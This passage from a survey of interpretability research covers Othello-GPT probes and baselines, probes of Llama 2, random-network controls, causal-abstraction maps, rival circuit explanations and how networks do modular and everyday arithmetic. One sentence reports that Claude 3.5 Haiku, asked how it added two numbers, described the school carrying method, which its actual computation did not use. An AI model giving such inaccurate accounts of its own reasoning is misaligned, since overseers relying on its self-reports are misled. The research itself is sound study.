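Garg tested whether simple descriptions of the moves could match the accuracy of the Othello probes. Always guessing "empty" is right 46 per cent of the time. A method that uses only the move number and the position of the square is right 62 per cent of the time. Adding which player placed a disc on the square, and how long ago, raises this to about 80 per cent. This is the baseline for a question about flips, since the method does not track which discs have changed colour. Perfect accuracy is possible because the moves completely determine the board.

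| Probe, as Garg retrained it | Accuracy | Share of the headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 74.5% | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 89.2% | 45% |
| Linear, mine or theirs | 98.6% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white is therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. But the network did represent them, as the last row shows, so a score below the floor doesn't prove that a network lacks the information. The researchers may just have chosen the wrong labels.

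The nonlinear probe's 45 per cent is probably too low, because Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than Li and colleagues used. If Li and colleagues' probe kept its 98.3 per cent accuracy on Garg's test, it would recover about 91 per cent of the headroom.

### Other models and other games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Pretraining on ordinary text didn't generally help, and often made the models worse.

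Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes because probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a representation is arranged as a whole. They looked instead for a linear transformation that would turn one model's representations into another's. After the transformation, the similarity between representations ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, which they regard as stronger evidence than probes provide that the models learn the board.

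This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models compared had trained on only 20,000 games. With that little data, the same kinds of model still made illegal moves about 15 to 18 per cent of the time on championship games and 27 to 38 per cent on random ones. Models that break the rules so often can't all represent the board accurately, so their similarity must come partly from something else. The study does show that very different models can learn to play legally.

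A network that plays legally most of the time doesn't necessarily represent the board reliably either. Li and colleagues also trained a network on only about 140,000 human championship games. Its top choice was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, yet a nonlinear probe could still read about 90 per cent of the squares correctly. But Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a network trained on championship games doesn't always treat the same board in the same way. It may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Finding good structure in one network therefore doesn't guarantee it in another with the same design.

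Cao and colleagues studied the network trained on random games. They found that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move breaks. They leave open whether the network uses this information. These scores also need a baseline, because a move onto an occupied square repeats an earlier entry in the list, and detecting a repeat requires no knowledge of the board.

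### From the board to the moves

If the network uses its board to find legal moves, some of its hidden units should respond to the patterns that make moves legal. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such units with decision trees, which predict a unit's activity from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Each series had up to four questions, which could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. A typical rule is that a unit becomes active when one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is "theirs", and the one after that is "mine". This pattern makes it legal to move to the empty square.

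In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 units well, with an $R^2$ above 0.7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when Singh and colleagues replaced such units with the trees' outputs, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the units instead.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the units do the job that their rules describe. For each square, they switched off the units for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal, and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. The move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 28.7 per cent of the first group and 9.4 per cent of the second. So the rules identify units that matter for a particular pattern, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability without them. The researchers conclude that they haven't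 found all the mechanisms involved. Their method also leaves out the parts of the network that compute flips, and more than half the units in layer 5 don't fit a short rule.

### Places, truth and users

Othello is unusual because its rules are known exactly and anyone can work out the correct board. Garg also re-examined three claims about language models. The ceiling is unknown for these, so Garg set it to 1. This can only lower a positive $U$, and a better method for calculating the floor would lower it further, so the shares below are approximate.

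Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama 2 represents where places are and when things happened. The table gives $R^2$ for the published probes on the smaller and larger versions of the model. Garg's floor uses only the spelling of each name, broken into runs of two to four characters.

| What the probe predicts | Floor from spelling | Published probes | Share of the headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
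| Places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 and 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | −17% and 4% |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 and 0.83 | 46% and 58% |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 and 0.89 | 75% and 86% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 and 0.75 | 21% and 54% |

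The claim holds up for the world and the United States, although spelling accounts for a surprisingly large part of the raw scores. It doesn't hold up for New York, where many names contain a borough or a street number. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but a larger model might just make better use of these clues in the names.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) claimed that language models represent whether a statement is true as a direction in their activations. Garg found that the evidence for this is strongest when a probe trained on one kind of statement is also accurate on another. Probes trained on number comparisons correctly classified 97 per cent of statements about Spanish–English translations, while a method that used only the wording did no better than guessing. But when training and testing used the same kind of number comparison, wording alone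 was enough to classify at least 97 per cent correctly.

Not every transfer worked. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another was right about only 7 per cent of statements that one number is smaller. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the probe had learned something systematic other than truth. It may have learned whether the first number was the larger one, which makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model was right 55 per cent of the time, which is better but still close to guessing.

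Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes to argue that Llama 2 represents a user's age, gender, education and social class. Their best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, but a method that only counted words and short runs of letters was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, so the wording of the conversations explains most of the results. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with those attributes, which put the answers in the text by design. Llama 2 may still represent these attributes, but the scores can't show that it does.

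A better test would use text whose wording doesn't give the answer away. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran such a test on a different question, whether a model represents the capabilities a request calls for. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes of Llama 3.1 were correct about 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for methods that used only the text.

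## Do these methods find structure in untrained networks too?

Control tasks and Garg's floor estimate how much of a probe's score has nothing to do with what the network learned. A more direct check is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights, since training can't explain anything that still turns up. Some saliency maps failed a version of this test, because they hardly changed when researchers scrambled the weights. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even interventions can fail it too.

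### The salmon in the scanner

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, takes its name from a neuroscience study. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to correlate with the emotional situations. The result was wrong because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. If 100 places have no connection with the photographs, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test anyway, about five will pass.

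The researchers did something similar with BERT. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged its activity over the words of each sentence. Several patterns in this activity correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove those correlations. But a simple probe could also predict the sentiment to some extent, and this may not be due to chance, because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activity. A sentence with "awful" in it therefore leaves a different average from one with "wonderful".

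The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- *Estimation error.* The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests, as with the salmon.
- *Misspecification.* None of the explanations under consideration fits well. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly on Othello-GPT because the network keeps track of "mine" and "yours" instead.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the evidence can't single one out.
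- *A mismatch between measurement and claim.* Researchers show that a probe can read sentiment from a network's activity, then report that the network works out sentiment.

Better statistics can deal with estimation error, and a comparison with random networks exposes many mismatches. According to the paper, the deeper problem is non-identifiability, which a tiny network can illustrate. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose researchers look for the part responsible for this behaviour by switching off the rest of the network. Keeping only $A$ reproduces the output, and so does keeping only $B$. The two explanations are the same size, so preferring smaller ones doesn't help researchers choose between them.

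A different intervention can distinguish the rival explanations. If researchers set $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that mentions only $B$ predicts 0. Only the explanation with both units predicts the output correctly in every such case. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

### Dictionaries from random networks

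People can often name the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which can make them seem like concepts the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models from the Pythia family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on three random versions of each. The first had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and the third did too, except that it kept the trained model's representations of individual words. As a control, they also used the trained model but replaced every word with new random noise each time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

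The dictionaries were scored on a sample of 100 entries each. A language model described what each entry responded to, then used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in a set of passages. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions scored relatively worse in the smallest model.

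Random networks can do this well because they don't destroy the structure of the text. Suppose a word's representation $x$ is a mixture of a few active features. We can write this as $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the features and is mostly zeros, and $D$ says how to mix them. Multiplying by a random table of weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The mixing has changed, but $z$ is the same, so there is still a short list of features for an autoencoder to find. A real network also has nonlinear steps. In small simulations, these did not remove the structure and may have made it sharper. Heap and colleagues do not settle how much of their result each effect explains.

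They could still tell the trained networks apart by looking at how many different words activated an entry. If $p_i$ is the share of an entry's activity that falls on word $i$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An entry that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones, because most of their entries responded to only one or a few words. One entry from the twelfth layer of an untrained model responded most strongly to "trainers". Only the trained models had entries that were active on many different words and still fitted their descriptions.

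So the descriptions of the random networks' entries were accurate, but the features they described were simple ones already in the text. Heap and colleagues don't deny that autoencoders also find learned features. They cite two earlier studies, on one-layer language models and on chess, in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones. They object to using a high average score as proof that a dictionary contains learned concepts.

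If the entries match a model's concepts, they should be useful in practice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using them improves probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the model Gemma 2 9B. Training a probe means finding the right direction among thousands of numbers, so a ready-made list of concepts should help most when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable.

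They tested whether adding autoencoder probes would help a researcher who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it lowered the average test score slightly. It brought no average gain when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. With wrong labels in the training data, an autoencoder probe did no better than an ordinary linear probe, and on eight tasks with a distribution shift it often did worse.

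One of those eight tasks shows how a probe made of named concepts can still rely on a spurious cue. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and the shifted test used other languages. The probe used eight dictionary entries, including one for mentions of living rooms but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant entry raised the AUC on the shifted test by 0.024.

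These results count against the dictionaries as practical tools, but they are weaker evidence about whether the entries are real features. This is because an ordinary probe can use any direction in the activity, including those an autoencoder would have found.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

Interventions test what the network uses, so they seem safer than probes and dictionaries. But researchers first need a *map* from parts of the network's activity to steps of an algorithm, and they usually train this map.

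Take the task of looking at two pairs of objects and saying whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, and then compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers use an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on a first input, say one in which both pairs match. The right answer is yes.
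2. Run it on a second input in which the left pair doesn't match.
3. Use the map to find the part of the activity that stands for "the left pair matches", and copy that part from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the answer changes to no, as it would if someone made the same swap in the algorithm.

If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activity in the two runs and $\phi$ is the map, the edited activity is

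$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_1), \phi(h_2))\big)$$

The score is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be as complicated as we like, a perfect score is always possible. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as sentences and digital images can.
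2. Different inputs always produce different activity, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly under some map. Roughly, this is because the input can always be recovered from the network's activity. A complicated enough map can recover the input, compute the steps of any algorithm itself, and then produce activity that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The network only has to preserve the input and respond to the activity the map produces.

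Untrained networks usually break the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but Sutter and colleagues' experiments do. On the task with two pairs, their most complicated map scored over 80 per cent on a small network with random weights. They also used sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm first works out the order of the names. Pythia models with random weights, at every size they tried, matched this algorithm 100 per cent of the time, although the models couldn't do the task.

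In the 410-million-parameter model, the score for linear maps, which only rotate the activity, rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start.

Allowing only linear maps for this reason assumes that the network encodes its features linearly. If it doesn't, a linear map can miss a step that the network uses, and a low score could mean either that the step is missing or that it is encoded in another way. In the small network, for example, linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in all three. One could conclude from the linear maps that the intermediate results fade by the third layer, and from the nonlinear maps that they remain throughout. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can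 also link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a step that researchers were looking for.

Philosophers faced a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that saying an object runs a program becomes trivial if any mapping from physical states to the program's states is allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that a claim about which algorithm a network runs only makes sense relative to a class of permitted maps. They note that a rotation was enough to find the pair-matching algorithm in a trained network, and that as of 2025 nobody had found a nonlinear variable of this kind in a large language model. Some small networks do have such variables. For example, some that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols store each symbol as a direction and its position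 as a magnitude.

Geiger and colleagues think that the choice of maps should depend on what helps with generalisation and prediction. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. They trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with other names. A map that has merely memorised how to get the right answers should fail this way. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false matches without ruling out nonlinear features in advance.

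### Counting rival explanations

In very small networks, researchers can list every possible explanation and count how many pass a given test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

First they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves. They found 85, each with an average of about 536 ways to label its units as logic gates. That makes 45,543 explanations in total. Then they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

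The number of possible labels is so high partly because a unit's activity has no built-in threshold between true and false. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.1 when its inputs, A and B, are both false, 0.6 when one is true and 1.0 when both are. The unit computes "A or B" if the threshold is set at 0.3, and "A and B" if it is set at 0.8. There are choices like this for every unit, so the number of possible combinations multiplies across the network.

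Some of the rivals are hardly rivals at all. In another of their XOR networks, four formulas passed the intervention test, among them

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big)$$

These match the same pairs of units, and the second formula is the first with true and false swapped at the intermediate steps. Other rivals differ in substance because they place the same step in different units.

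Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. But when a network of fixed size had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. This suggests that having to compute more functions reduces the number of rival explanations for a network, though the networks were tiny. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

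They also found rival explanations in untrained networks, but only in ones whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate. Such a network does compute the gate, so an explanation of how it does so isn't a false discovery in the way the dead salmon's apparent brain activity was.

A network can also be well organised and still have many explanations. The network with units $A$ and $B$ is orderly, and it has two explanations because it has a redundant part. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a network. Uniqueness matters more for anyone who claims to have found *the* algorithm the network runs.

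### What a claim of structure has to show

Comparing a trained network with untrained ones is cheap. For a probe, nobody has to retrain the original network, and 20 random versions can be enough. If $B$ is the number of random versions and $b$ of them score at least as well as the trained network, the chance of such a result when training made no difference is at most about

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

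If the trained network beats all 20, this is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing results, using 100 random versions each time. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random BERT. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage tended to grow in the later layers and a test on 1,000 sentences could miss a modest advantage. The middle layers passed the test for parts of speech. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it comes directly from the individual words.

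The third result, from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, was about the locations of places. The random versions kept the trained word representations, so the test measured only what the later layers add. The word representations alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers improved slightly on the word representations, and by the end they scored far above the random versions. So the model builds up some knowledge of geography as it processes a name, but less than the raw score suggests.

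Researchers who claim that training produced some structure should therefore show that the claim passes this comparison with untrained networks, using the same measure and method. To claim that the network also uses the structure, they need interventions, with a map that is simple or that works on inputs unlike those used to train the map. To claim one particular mechanism, they need an intervention for which rival explanations predict a different result. If they know of no such intervention, they can still report what the remaining explanations have in common, for example that either of two pathways is enough on its own.

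Othello-GPT's representation of the board does well by these standards. Nanda and colleagues made the network's moves suit an edited board just by adding a fixed direction to its activations. A more complicated map might have achieved the same result by computing the legal moves itself.

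## Do trained networks follow general rules or many special cases?

A network that always gives the right answer could be applying one rule or recalling a separate stored answer for every question. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) counts how many numbers can be set independently in each case for modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a number $p$. A table that treats each of the $p^2$ possible sums separately has $p^2(p-1)$ such numbers, while a rule that scores each possible answer only by how far it is from the right one has $p-1$. For $p = 113$, the table has 1,430,128 and the rule has 112, yet the two can produce exactly the same outputs.

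A network that correctly answers sums held out of its training can't be relying only on a memorized table, but it could be using either one general rule or a few hundred partial rules that together cover most cases. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which, and they have done so most thoroughly for modular addition.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network eventually got nearly all the other sums right, and the researchers worked out how it computed them.

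Imagine the numbers 0 to 6 spaced evenly round a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers modulo 7 then means adding their angles. To find 3 + 5, the method gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(3+5-c)}{7}\right)$$

where each $k$ is a *frequency*, the number of times the circle goes round as we count from 0 to 7. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens at $c = 1$, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1.

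| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $k = 1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with $k = 1, 2, 3$ | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by only 0.38. With three, it leads by 3.5, because the waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else. With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are so close that a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would lead by at least 2.4.

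The hard part is getting from two separate numbers to their sum. The network represents each number by sines and cosines, and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry, in which $w = 2\pi k/113$:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 hidden units closely followed a short formula with a single frequency, and replacing those units with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, so the network does use the circles. The rest of the output is mostly noise, since removing it lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

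The network learned the circle method gradually, not through a lucky discovery, even though its accuracy on held-out sums jumped suddenly after about 10,000 training steps. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the output at each stage of training and measured how much worse the network did on its training sums. The damage grew steadily from about step 1,400, as the circle method replaced memorised answers. The jump came when weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or some other regulariser, although Sheppard and colleagues' networks for modular division eventually generalised without one.

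### The clock and the pizza

Another network may not learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59, one standard and one with fixed attention. The fixed attention always gave the two numbers equal weight, which left the network without an easy way to multiply. They call the method that multiplies sines and cosines the Clock, and found that the network with fixed attention used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

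The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices. This requires nothing harder than an absolute value. The score for an answer $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

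The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with $k = 1$, the first factor is 0.62, so the lead shrinks from 0.38 to 0.23. For 3 + 6, the first factor is only 0.22 and the lead is 0.08, because 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. With $k = 2$, the same pair has a factor of 0.90, so a second frequency can make up for the weakness of the first.

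When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. This network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel.

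Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that networks thought to use two different methods, the Clock and the Pizza, actually use the same one. If they are right, these networks aren't evidence against the idea that the task determines the algorithm. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues and grouped the hidden units by frequency. In both networks, over 99 per cent of the variation in each group's inputs lay in two dimensions and formed the same disc, which comes from adding positions as the Pizza does. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

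That may go too far, because the disc appears at the first layer of hidden units and the original study also found a difference in the outputs. On a scale where 1 means that the distance between the two numbers does not affect the right answer's score, the Clock network got 0.85 and the Pizza network 0.17. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, formed a four-dimensional shape at the same layer, though the disc is a flattened version of that shape.

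### What the task fixes and what chance fixes

The case for a single algorithm is stronger at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder allows several numbers, but only 10 fits both. The networks do something similar with waves, where each frequency favours a set of answers spread over the whole range and only the right answer is in all the sets. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers.

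They also calculate how many frequencies a network needs if it picks them at random. For sums modulo $n$, the right answer leads by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if the number of frequencies $m$ satisfies

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$, a probability of 0.9 and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six random frequencies are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. For $n = 10{,}000$ it is 8.8, so nine are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

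When $n$ is a prime number such as 113, the frequencies a network uses are fairly clearly a matter of luck. All frequencies work equally well, since switching between them only changes the order of the numbers round the circle, so the random seed can determine which ones a network uses without making it better or worse. When $n$ was 66, networks tended to use frequencies that divide 66 exactly, so the task also influenced the choice. The architecture matters too, since networks with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the numbers learn every possible frequency instead of a handful.

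These networks don't resemble Wolfram's automata, whose solutions seemed to have little in common beyond their results. But how much the networks have in common depends on how abstractly we describe them, because a description that leaves out more detail fits more networks. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of the same search program that store their data differently.

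Whether a network looks orderly also depends on how researchers analyse it. Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers looking for waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, with $3^1 = 3$ and $3^5 = 5$. To multiply 3 by 5, we can add the exponents to get 6, and $3^6$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, just as 15 does. Arranging the numbers by exponent shows that the networks use a few clean frequencies and multiply by adding exponents. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a network disorganised, as Kumar and colleagues did with their skull network.

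### Addition in language models

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, and nobody trains it until it gets every sum right. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do arithmetic. Most of their detailed results are for Llama3-8B.

They first copied activity from one problem into another to find the parts of the model that matter. With the rest of the model set to its average activity, these parts preserved 96 per cent of the score for the right answer. In the later layers, about 200 hidden units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. Many of these units respond to simple patterns. One becomes active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226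 − 68, many units each raise the score of 158 a little, and no single unit picks it out.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". A program matched 91 per cent of the most important units to at least one pattern, though it counted any overlap above 60 per cent as a match. Switching off all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong matched more of these units than the problems it got right, but the units promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly.

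In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about two of the same models and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a *helix*, which combines a straight line representing size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with a period of 10 goes round once every ten numbers, so it represents the last digit. In their account, the model combines the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum, much as the Clock does.

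To test this, they replaced the model's actual activity for a number with the closest point on the fitted helix. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual activity and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did less well on other tasks. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the actual activity, and did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions. So the helix doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

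Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an account somewhere between general rules and many special cases. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the model estimated the size of the answer, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer instead described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

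### Do these accounts conflict?

These papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A wave with a period of 100 rises and falls once between 0 and 99, so a unit that follows it looks like a detector for a range of answers. A unit that follows a wave with a period of 10 looks like a detector for a last digit. Each unit in Nanda and colleagues' small network, examined alone, also favours a large set of answers, most of them wrong. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes a similar point about addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where several parallel computations, each ambiguous alone, together determine the answer.

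The best evidence about that model comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does not add on a circle with a period of 12, as one might expect for months.

Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activity between tasks. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with "February", and activity from a question about August made it answer a plain sum with 14 (or, oddly, 114). They traced the addition to 28 hidden units in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's units. The same 28 units are used for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other hidden units in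 the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 units fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the units in each group jointly represent the sum for that period.

Kumar and colleagues would call this a unified representation, since the model reuses one adder for several kinds of thing. A model can contain a general rule like this and still answer badly. When the model was wrong about months, for instance about twenty months after October, it had often computed the correct sum of 30 and then failed to turn it into a month. In 63 per cent of tests on months, including questions the model got wrong, copying the activity into a plain sum produced the correct total, if we count totals that were too large by exactly 100 as correct.

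In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found something similar in Gemma 2 2B. Their probes could read the first digit of the correct sum from the model's later layers more than 90 per cent of the time, on a test where half the model's own answers were wrong. It seems unlikely that the probes were doing the addition themselves, because the two original numbers were readable at layer 5 and the correct sum was not. Sun and colleagues think the model holds partial, noisy information about the answer that the probes clean up.

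Some disagreement remains. The 28 units account for one step of addition in one model, while Nikankin and colleagues studied 16 layers and four operations and found that about 45 per cent of the important units for each operation were unique to it. Nobody has shown that these models multiply or divide using a mechanism as simple as the one for addition. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports, however, that in several Llama models the units mostly keep the same kind of pattern whether a problem is in symbols, words or code. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that one model may also use both heuristics and exact calculation.

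For addition, then, "many special cases" describes the parts fairly well, but together the parts form an approximate rule. On sums of numbers below 100, Llama3.1-8B was right 98 per cent of the time and GPT-J only 80.5 per cent.

### Planets without gravity

A network can also learn regularities that are excellent for its own task and useless for a closely related one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Newton's law of gravity produced all these orbits:

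$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

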